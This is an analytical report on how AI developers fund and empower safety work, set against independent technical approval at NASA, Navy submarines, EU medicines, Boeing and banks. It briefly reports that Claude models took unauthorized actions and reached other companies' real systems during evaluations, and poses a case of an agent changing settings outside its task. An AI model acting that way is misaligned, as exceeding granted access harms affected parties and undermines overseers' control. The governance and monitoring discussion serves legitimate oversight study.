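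Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

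Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous current or former insiders with a stake in the dispute, but Leike's public statement supports their claim of a compute shortage. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and one said the team had lacked compute from the start. The sources also said that, without Sutskever, no one on the team had enough influence to secure the compute the company had promised.

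Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. That research strategy is defensible and would justify a smaller Superalignment budget, but it does not explain why the company had publicly promised a larger one ten months earlier.

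No single successor had taken over the team's work by 2026. OpenAI had also dissolved its AGI Readiness group. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams now handle dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, though OpenAI denies having disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI says these staff all report to Jain. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization".

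The Next Web makes a fair case for spreading safety work across engineering teams. A central safety team may file warnings that nobody acts on, whereas experts who work alongside the engineers can get a fault fixed. But no single team then sees all the risks together, and the people who assess a model work inside the organisation that is trying to release it.

### Decisions that moved resources towards safety

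Anthropic disclosed on 31 August 2026 that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The transfer had begun in early April, months before the summer's incidents became known. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from reinforcement learning and from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

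Anthropic credits its security team with directing the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, wherever necessary. It is unusual for a technical team to have this authority over other teams' staffing. Anthropic does not name the executive who approved the transfer, but the security team very likely needed the leadership's support to redirect so much of the company. The transfer was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members returned to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

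Anthropic acknowledged that, even with the extra staff, the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Claude models gained access to other companies' real computer systems during such evaluations. A large shift of staff can therefore still leave a gap if whoever directs it overlooks an area of risk.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It told reporters that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This compute is for the ongoing monitoring of its models and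 is unrelated to the 20% it had promised for research. OpenAI did not say who had decided to slow its work that month.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 staff, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already transferred dozens of other technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run finished models. It also delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

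Amodei called the resulting delays costly, and he announced this one only 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Like OpenAI's pauses, these decisions support letting executives control resources. But executives can also move the people back, and no published rule requires them to ask the evaluators first.

### Safety's share of compute and staff

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety. The share was about 12% for research and development driven by AI itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic considers both estimates conservative, and that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on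 people than on processors.

Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. By then most of the teams in the spring transfer had finished, and Anthropic had not yet disclosed the summer's incidents. A single week may also be unusual, since a large training run can change every other project's share. The 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's old pledge, because Anthropic measured a share of the research compute it used in one week, whereas OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date.

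OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent figure. Even less information is available about staffing. Anthropic has announced how many people it moved, but not what share of its technical workforce works on safety. A group of 150 engineers would be 15% of a company of 1,000 but only 3% of a company of 5,000. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor measurements like these, which would make them more reliable than figures a company calculates about itself.

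### Ring-fenced budgets

A ring-fenced budget reserves money, processors or working time that executives cannot reassign. It would let the evaluator start her retest without waiting for the other team's processors. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes a separate fund for OpenAI's safety teams that does not depend on the company's growth, so that team members can oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods.

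The Superalignment pledge shows that a compute budget for safety work should state what the percentage is a share of, how often the company measures it, and who may release unused compute to other teams. For example, a developer could reserve a set share of its research processor-hours each quarter and let other teams borrow them only if the head of safety agrees. The rule should also set a minimum testing period, because reserved processors are of little use if the launch is four days away.

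By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so leaving 1% of that capacity idle would waste almost $100 million a quarter. A rigid budget could also hamper safety work itself. If Anthropic had reserved all of its alignment researchers' time for alignment work, its security team could not have called on them in April.

Executives may also relabel ordinary work as safety research to meet the target. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address the related problem of limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. They concede that no classification will be perfect because the boundary is fuzzy, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. A safety budget could apply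 the same principle by excluding projects that are not clearly safety research.

Checking the classification requires detailed records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the processor-hours, user and purpose of each workload, classify the entries and publish the totals. It warns that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but argues that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Keeping such a log would take staff time and expose sensitive research to the auditors, but it would have shown how much compute the Superalignment team received.

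### Separate reporting lines and protection from dismissal

Caputo also wants safety teams to report directly to the board or a similar body. He models this on independent government agencies. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for instance, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. The directors would receive the evaluator's result directly, and the board could also set the team's pay and budget.

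The drawbacks are slower decisions and greater distance from the engineers. Caputo accepts that executives would face more resistance, and that money spent on safety would not be available for useful products. A part-time committee such as OpenAI's SSC, which has no known staff of its own, would struggle to manage a team daily. An arrangement with fewer of these drawbacks would leave everyday management with the research organisation but let the head of safety take any dispute to the committee, which would have to approve her pay.

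Outside assessors don't depend on the company for promotion, but they may still depend on its resources. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI supplies the compute for their tests, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By contrast, some high-hazard industries fund their technical authorities separately from the projects those authorities check.

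Requiring board approval for dismissals would protect individuals more directly. Caputo suggests removal protections for members of OpenAI's safety teams and would have the board ratify their appointments. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. If board approval had been required, directors would have had to hear the reasons first, though they might well have agreed. The requirement would also make it harder for a company to remove someone who does poor work or leaks secrets, and directors would spend time on personnel disputes that they are badly placed to judge.

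The rule would also not have protected the Superalignment team, whose leaders resigned and whose other members OpenAI reassigned. To cover such a case, the rule would have to require board approval for closing a safety team or making any large cut to its staff or compute. Directors could then block a reorganisation meant to silence the team, but the requirement would also delay useful reorganisations, including an urgent transfer of engineers like Anthropic's.

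## Independent technical approval in other high-stakes organisations

NASA pays some of its engineers from budgets that project managers don't control, because those engineers must agree to serious risks before a spacecraft flies. The US Navy, European drug makers, Boeing and large banks have also given technical people a formal part in approving risky work. How much authority these people have varies widely. The law requires one of them to sign for every batch of medicine, while someone in a senior post at a bank may have no power to block anything. Like the evaluator in the launch case, many of them have had a worrying result, no proof and a manager with a deadline.

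### NASA: Challenger, Columbia and the technical authorities

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The night would be freezing, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints. The coldest earlier launch, at 12°C, had produced some of the worst leaks.

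NASA's booster managers disputed Thiokol's reasons for recommending against the Challenger launch, though one said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for time to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the company's recommendation without polling the other engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

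In practice the Challenger launch needed Thiokol's approval, but the company's managers could give it without the agreement of the engineers who understood the seals. Those managers also had a large customer to please. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute, so nobody with authority over both sides could review it.

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers (permissions to fly without meeting a requirement). The board wanted NASA's headquarters to fund it directly and give it no responsibility for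 cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte's reason, as quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, was that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

NASA already had safety staff. After Challenger, a presidential commission criticised a "silent safety" system that had too few people and lacked independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much stronger safety system, but concluded that the shuttle's managers and engineers had been overconfident and had put cumbersome rules ahead of the fundamentals of safety.

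NASA first placed the new authority in its chief engineer's office. The task group that monitored the shuttle's return to flight said in a statement on SpaceRef, a space news site, that this took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. NASA now has three kinds of technical authority, for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, and delegates these to people at its centres around the country.

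According to an older NASA guide, the agency funds engineering technical authorities separately from the projects they check, and engineering managers at their centres sign their appraisals. A project manager who dislikes a technical authority's judgement therefore can't cut that person's pay. NASA reviewed this funding in its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) and kept it. Separate funding can still run short, and in its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), NASA told its technical authorities to plan for the risk of underfunding in health and medicine.

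The NASA directive on spaceflight projects has separate rules for technical authority and for formal dissent. An objection goes through these steps:

1. The project manager and the technical authority try to agree.
2. If they can't, their superiors take up the dispute, which can rise level by level to NASA's administrator.
3. In the meantime, the manager may proceed at his own risk if he thinks that is best for the project, but he must inform the next level of management and of technical authority.

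A technical authority must also agree to any safety risk that remains after the engineers have done what they can to reduce it. If the risk is to people's lives, those people or their representatives must consent, and the manager must formally accept the risk. A project manager cannot waive the technical authority's approval, but the administrator can overrule the technical authority.

In June 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch the shuttle Discovery over the objections of the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor. They opposed the launch because foam might break off from parts of the fuel tank that NASA had not yet redesigned. Griffin reasoned that NASA might lose the shuttle to falling foam but not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. Discovery flew in July and came home safely. One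 safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he knew about the objections when he made the final decision, and it was clear to everyone that he had accepted the risk.

Boeing's Starliner capsule tested the arrangement again in June 2024, when it carried two astronauts to the space station. Several thrusters failed on approach, and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. NASA had to decide whether to bring the crew home in it. Charles Precourt, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, later recalled that parts of the agency "were not in concurrence" during that decision, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. He said many staff believed the only aim was to find a way to return the crew on Starliner. The capsule came back without a crew, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

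The objectors prevailed on the return, but the launch had gone ahead despite known faults. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator told staff that nobody had fully understood the thruster failures on earlier test flights, and that more than thirty scheduled launch attempts had built up pressure and fatigue. NASA had also supervised Boeing so lightly that it lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence, which made its right to approve the capsule much less useful. The investigators' report, which SpaceQ quotes, found that the NASA office in charge of the contract "prioritized provider success over technical rigor".

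The office in charge also investigated itself at first. NASA did not declare a mishap, although the cost was a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category. According to the report on Precourt's panel, a formal declaration would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation. Whoever classifies an event may therefore also decide which experts examine it. Isaacman was criticising decisions made before he took over, which is easier than criticising his own, but an independent team commissioned by NASA had similar findings.

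In May 2026, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman made the associate administrator the agency's chief engineer as well (Isaacman, 2026, *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*). The offices that run missions now report directly to Isaacman, which he argues leaves the associate administrator free to give objective advice. But the associate administrator still oversees the centres where most technical authorities work, and Isaacman wants the technical authorities to operate with "rigorous impatience". He also ordered a 60-day review of how to strengthen them while keeping them independent, and of whether to add a technical authority for the staff who operate spacecraft.

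### US Navy submarines

The submarine Thresher sank during a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, two months later. According to *SUBSAFE Program*, by the veterans' group Thresher Base, the programme seeks "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover if something goes wrong. It doesn't try to cover every danger of serving on a submarine, and this narrow purpose lets the Navy write precise requirements, down to individual valves and welds.

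Slides from the U.S. Navy divide authority over a submarine's certificate among three parties:

- the programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the submarine on time and within budget;
- the independent technical authority, which sets the requirements and judges whether a design or a departure from them is acceptable;
- the independent safety and quality authority, which checks that the work met the requirements.

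The programme manager can choose between technically acceptable options but can't declare an option acceptable or confirm that the shipyard did the work properly. The Navy pays and promotes all the officials involved, and they share a chain of command, so senior officers settle any deadlock.

Auditors examine both individual submarines and the shipyards and offices that work on them. According to a separate U.S. Navy presentation, the audit of the submarine itself is critical to certifying it for sea trials and unrestricted operations. A shortage of evidence therefore delays the submarine. The evaluator in the launch case faces the opposite default, because her company will release the model on schedule unless someone intervenes.

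SUBSAFE has the best loss record of the five. By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had no SUBSAFE certificate, so no certified submarine has sunk.

SUBSAFE has weakened at times. In 2003 testimony reproduced by SpaceRef, the Navy described later reviews that found a generally lax attitude towards aspects of submarine configuration (what is installed on each vessel). The Navy concluded that safety organisations need "sufficient authority and organizational freedom without external pressure". It also trains everyone in the programme each year, from new workers to admirals.

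Knowing about a good system is not enough to reproduce it. NASA (2002) studied the Navy's methods and identified their main features, including the sparing use of waivers, a separate organisation to verify compliance and a central technical authority. NASA finished this interim report in December 2002, less than two months before the space shuttle Columbia broke apart.

The Navy takes a different approach in Naval Reactors, the office responsible for nuclear propulsion. In testimony that SpaceRef published, its head described telling a group of safety specialists that he planned to put them out of their jobs. He wanted managers to make safety part of their ordinary work, so that nobody would need to monitor or remind them. This is a reasonable objection to separate approval, because a manager who expects a specialist to catch mistakes may look less carefully for them. However, Naval Reactors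 is itself a powerful technical authority, whose director serves for eight years and controls the design and operation of the reactors. Its example therefore offers little support for leaving safety to managers who answer mainly for cost and schedule.

### The Qualified Person in European medicines

No manufacturer in the European Union may release a batch of finished medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. Pharmaceutical Technology's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains that this person bears individual responsibility and liability, and that American law has no equivalent post. Every company with a manufacturing licence must name at least one, according to ECA Academy's *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?*. The company can't choose someone for loyalty alone, because the 2001 directive on human medicines specifies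 the education and practical experience the job requires.

A regulator decides whether a drug is worth authorising, and the Qualified Person then checks each batch against an existing specification. According to NSF-DBA's *Draft Annex 16* (2013), the company that holds the authorisation has ultimate responsibility for how the medicine performs over its lifetime, while the Qualified Person must ensure that a particular batch meets the authorisation, the EU's manufacturing standards and the relevant laws.

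The Qualified Person who certifies a batch of medicine can't personally repeat every test. The European Commission's final guidelines, *Annex 16* (2015), took effect in April 2016. ECA Academy's *Finally published* distinguishes a short set of duties that she must ensure personally from a longer set that she may delegate. For the delegated work she may rely on the company's quality system, so false records could still lead her to certify a bad batch. The guidelines also let her certify a batch after something unexpected happens during manufacturing, provided the medicine still meets its registered specifications and the possible effects have been assessed.

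The manufacturer usually pays the Qualified Person and can dismiss her under national employment law. But the directive requires the manufacturer to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly, which makes it risky to dismiss her for refusing to sign. The chief executive can't give a manager permission to release the batch without certification. The manager can ask another Qualified Person to examine the batch, but she would take on the same personal responsibility if she signed.

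This is the strongest formal power of the five, but its effect is hard to measure. Manufacturers don't publish how many batches their Qualified Persons refuse, and the injuries those refusals prevent can't be counted. A comparison with the United States doesn't establish the effect either, because the two systems differ in many other ways and both produce mostly reliable medicines.

### Boeing engineers who act for the regulator

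The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some employees on Boeing's payroll carry out checks on its behalf (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better. As Jensen and Meckling would expect, giving these engineers the decision has a drawback, because their employer wants to sell the aircraft.

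In a 2020 letter quoted by Claims Journal (2020), members of Congress wrote that problems with this delegation system "played key contributing roles" in the two 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had also sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on members of the unit. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses a 2016 survey, before either crash, in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded had perceived undue pressure.

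Technical reviewers may not enforce a rule even when it is clear and written down, as happened with a cockpit alert on Boeing's 737 MAX. The alert was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the air disagreed, but it did not work on most of the aircraft. According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the company's decision to delay the repair. The FAA's acting head later explained that safety regulations didn't require the alert, but once it was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one.

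The problem extended beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer named Kucera who had to prepare General Electric's engines to pass tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA. He said this would "cross a line that should not be crossed". Engineers could not always count on the regulator either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". A right of appeal to an outside authority can hurt the person who refuses approval if that authority sides with the company.

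Congress changed the system in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve new members of delegated units and prohibits supervisors at large aircraft manufacturers from interfering with their work. Interference includes threats, harassment and giving unit members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The law also requires FAA safety advisers to work with the units and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations.

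The pressure did not end at once. In August 2021, Stars and Stripes quoted an FAA manager's finding that Boeing's structure provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference. Employees had gained legal protection, but the panel warned that Boeing could still retaliate through their pay and the rankings it used for furloughs.

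US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and company engineers with delegated authority had checked many of the aircraft those airlines flew. This doesn't excuse what happened with the 737 MAX, but it suggests that delegating regulatory work to company employees can be compatible with a very good safety record.

### Chief risk officers in banks

Chief risk officers oversee risk across a whole bank, including risks that a single trading desk may not notice. They may set limits or approve large transactions, but their powers are mainly up to each bank, and executives can often change those limits. Federal Reserve rules now require the chief risk officer of a large American bank to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but the rules do not give the officer a general veto.

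Among the five arrangements, banking has the most useful statistics. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
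- whether he was an executive officer;
- whether he was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how his pay, apart from shares and options, compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

A statistical method called principal component analysis combined the six into one index, so that Ellul and Yerramilli didn't have to choose the weights themselves. They then compared the index with "tail risk", a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. In simplified form, their main equation is:

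Tail risk this year = α + β × (index last year) + γ × (other characteristics last year) + bank effect + year effect

A negative β means a bank with a stronger risk function last year tends to have smaller extreme losses this year. The year effect removes shocks that hit every bank, and the bank effect removes anything about a bank that doesn't change, such as a permanently cautious culture. β therefore measures how changes in a bank's risk management relate to changes in its losses.

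Ellul and Yerramilli found a negative β, meaning that banks with higher scores on the index had lower tail risk. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a tail risk 5.4% lower in the version without bank effects and 13.2% lower in the version with them. The average loss on the worst days was 4.7%, so these differences are equivalent to a loss of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead. During 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against generalising from the size of the effects in those two years, because the effects are larger than in normal times and the comparison can't account for every difference between banks.

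The study measures the risk officer's standing but does not measure the officer's power to refuse. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or equivalent by 2008, compared with 40% in 1994, so having the title did not prevent the crisis. The officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 20% of the observations. Banks with stronger risk functions seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the largest banks behaving differently from the rest.

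Lehman Brothers, an investment bank outside the sample, shows how executives can sideline a risk officer. On paper, the bank had a respected chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and a system of risk limits. Antoncic reportedly objected to its growing exposure to property and to loans for company takeovers. The examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court later documented that executives had raised or set aside the limits. In 2007 the executives moved Antoncic to a government relations post and gave her job to the finance chief. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. Nobody can know whether it would have survived if its executives had listened to her.

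### The five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | What it covers | Who pays and can dismiss the holder | How managers can challenge a refusal | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health | Technical requirements, waivers and remaining safety risks | NASA, through managers outside the project | Through both chains of command, up to the administrator | No crew deaths in flight since 2003, but Starliner launched with faults that nobody fully understood |
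| US Navy submarines | Technical authority, and safety and quality authority | Watertightness and the ability to recover | The Navy, through superiors other than the programme manager | To senior officers above all the parties | No certified submarine has sunk |
| EU medicines | Qualified Person | Each finished batch | Usually the manufacturer, which must tell the regulator if it replaces her unexpectedly | By asking another Qualified Person, who takes on the same responsibility | No public count of refusals |
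| Boeing | Employees acting for the FAA | Checks that the FAA has delegated | Boeing, though the FAA must approve new members | To FAA managers | Undue pressure before the 737 MAX crashes, and some opportunity for it afterwards |
| Banks | Chief risk officer | Risk across the bank, often without a veto | The bank, with a role for the board's risk committee | To the chief executive or the board | Stronger risk functions went with somewhat smaller extreme losses |

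### Limits of the evidence

Accidents are too rare to show reliably whether NASA's reforms worked. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in 113 shuttle flights, a rate of about 1.8% per flight. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired. If the reforms had made no difference, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%. NASA had also flown 87 safe missions in a row between Challenger and Columbia, under the organisation the accident board later condemned.

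The Navy's record is harder to attribute to luck. Even at a rate of one loss every ten years, much lower than before 1963, the chance of losing no submarines in the 58 years since Scorpion sank would be about 0.3%, assuming losses are independent. Safety clearly improved, but this doesn't show that SUBSAFE's approval process was the cause, because the Navy also changed its designs, materials, training and emergency equipment, and modern submarines differ greatly from those of 1915. NASA likewise added a sensor boom to inspect the shuttle in orbit and developed new models of how debris travels, so even a perfect record after 2003 would not have shown that the technical authority was responsible.

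Strong organisations may also choose strong controls. Ellul and Yerramilli considered this possibility and found that banks with the worst losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's culture shapes both the risks it takes and the people it hires to control them. After further statistical tests, they concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole relationship, but they accept that the two causes are very hard to separate.

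Investigators also look mainly at disasters. They find engineers who objected before an accident and managers who didn't listen, but rarely examine objections that managers rightly rejected or refusals that needlessly delayed a sound product. The published cases therefore make technical staff look right more often than they probably are. None of the five records includes a reliable count of unnecessary refusals, so the drawbacks of giving someone the power to refuse approval remain largely unknown.

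### Where the power held, and what AI developers lack

People with these powers did best when they could point to a requirement that everyone had accepted before the dispute. A Qualified Person who refuses a batch can name the specification it failed. The Thiokol engineers had no agreed minimum temperature for the seals, so they had to prove that the launch would fail. Boeing's faulty alert shows that a written requirement isn't enough if the person enforcing it depends on the company's goodwill. But without a requirement, an approver has only her own judgement to set against the manager's.

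AI developers have few requirements of this kind. In the launch case, a standard might allow an agent to change settings outside its task in no more than 1% of attempts. If 300 independent attempts produced no such change, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that the model met the standard, at least on tasks like those she tested. This calculation is easier than agreeing which tasks represent real use, what counts as an unauthorised change and whether 1% is acceptable. Drug makers can test each batch against the same specification, but a new AI model may be able to do things that nobody thought to test for in the old one.

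Developers also write their own safety frameworks, which is close to what Turcotte objected to at NASA. The minimum standards due under the White House accord may help, but they concern internal controls. A company could have excellent controls over who signs a release and still have no agreed standard for how safe the model must be.

No outside authority licenses the people who evaluate AI models or has to approve their appointment, so an executive can replace an evaluator with someone more agreeable without explaining the decision to anyone outside the company. European law, by contrast, sets the qualifications for the people who certify medicines, and manufacturers must tell the regulator if they suddenly replace one. The FAA can reject candidates Boeing proposes for its delegated unit. Licensing AI evaluators now would be difficult, because the field has no settled body of knowledge on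 which to examine them.

NASA and the Navy rely less on outside licences and more on separate management. The staff who can refuse approval have their own superiors, and at NASA they also have their own funding. An AI developer could copy this arrangement without waiting for a regulator or for better science. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already sits outside executive management, but the staff who produce its evidence still report to executives.

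In the Navy and in medicine, work also waits for approval by default, so a submarine stays in port until it is certified and a batch of medicine stays in the warehouse until someone signs for it. Some AI developers have similar rules for public release, but approval at that point comes too late for a model already in use inside the company. Internal use therefore calls for a power to halt an activity that has already begun.

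## Whether technical staff should hold a veto

How much power a veto would give the evaluator in the launch case depends on its terms. A fairly cautious version might set them like this:

- Holder: the evaluators who tested the model, acting through one official or a panel.
- Decisions: public release, internal deployment, and the start of a training run above a stated size.
- Grounds: staff have not finished a required test, or a test has shown a serious hazard that nobody can yet explain.
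- Duration: 30 days, renewable once if new evidence supports it.
- Override: a committee of the board can lift the veto, but no executive can.

The holder would have no say over budgets, prices or customers.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a similar list: training runs above a stated amount of compute, releases above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox. But the veto holder would belong to an independent team inside the company, and the company could not dismiss her. Her pay would come from a fund that all participating developers contribute to. A contract with an outside body would create the veto, and a law would later make it permanent.

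Internal deployment also belongs on the list. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, and warned that governance of such use appeared to be absent. Google DeepMind has since begun to review some large internal deployments, though its own committees conduct the reviews.

Who holds the veto matters as much as which decisions it covers. A single official can act quickly, but executives can focus their pressure on her, and nobody corrects her mistakes. A panel can outvote a mistaken member, but it is slower and makes responsibility less clear. If any qualified employee could block a release, management would struggle to silence them all, but the most worried of them would in effect set the company's policy.

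The argument for a technical veto rests on four claims:

1. Technical staff know more than executives about the hazard.
2. Executives have incentives to play it down.
3. Executives can overrule advice too easily.
4. A veto would prevent more harm than its mistaken blocks would cause.

A veto for technical staff could be a bad idea even if staff know more than executives, executives are biased, and staff's advice fails. Staff might block so many sound models that they do more damage than the executives would have done without a veto to restrain them.

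### Who knows enough to block a release

Jensen and Meckling's argument about specific knowledge favours moving the decision to the evaluator, who has watched the model for weeks. But the size of a hazard depends on how often the fault occurs and how much damage it does, and her tests mainly measure the first. Engineers who know customers' systems can better judge whether an altered access setting would expose a payroll or only produce an error message. The evaluator and the engineers may all be unaware of what customers would lose if the launch were delayed.

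Experts also disagree. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of alignment, stayed, although he put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Both were well informed and very worried, but they disagreed about whether to keep working there. If equally expert evaluators would disagree about a launch, the outcome depends on which of them happens to hold the veto.

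The cautious version reduces this problem because the evaluator would have to say only that the evidence does not yet rule out a serious fault, which she is competent to judge. If the chief executive appealed, the board committee would weigh the damage, the benefits and the drawbacks of waiting. The evaluator's knowledge is a good reason to let her judge whether the evidence is adequate, but a much weaker reason to let her decide whether a known risk is worth taking.

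### Incentives on both sides

The chief executive's incentive to launch too readily is a reason to give staff a veto only if their own incentives are better, and many staff own shares. An evaluator with $1 million in company shares loses $10,000 if a delay lowers the price by 1%. Her fear of being blamed for a harmful model biases her toward delay, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel out.

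To keep veto holders independent, a company could pay them in cash instead of shares, or let someone else pay them. *Who Can Say No?* gives the test of independence as "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". It cites the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron, signed its accounts and collapsed along with it.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that people outside a company may take longer to get information and to understand how the company works. Insiders get this knowledge more easily, but management can disband their committee, and they have less protection if they recommend something unpopular.

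### Whether advice would be enough

Advisers sometimes prevail without a veto. Schuett and colleagues report that an internal review committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. OpenAI's advisers may also have prevailed in the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company has not said whether they did.

In 2022 Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. A veto would have helped the board only if a rule had also required Axon to submit the plan to it.

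These cases don't show how often executives reject safety advice. *Who Can Say No?* asks developers to publish how many decisions they recorded and how many of those were challenged, changed as a result or stopped. If executives followed the advice 19 times out of 20, a veto would matter only in the remaining case, which might well be the launch with the most money at stake.

A veto could also give technical staff's advice more weight even if they never used it. Bank supervisors ask questions and issue warnings far more often than they give orders, and banks take the warnings seriously because an order may follow. The threat has to be believable, though, so an evaluator who would never block a launch has little more influence than an adviser. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a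 weekend in 2023.

### The price of a second approval

If technical staff hold a veto, a decision needs their approval as well as the chief executive's. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out when an extra approval is worth having. Each reviewer in their model sometimes approves bad projects and sometimes rejects good ones, and passes on only a yes or a no.

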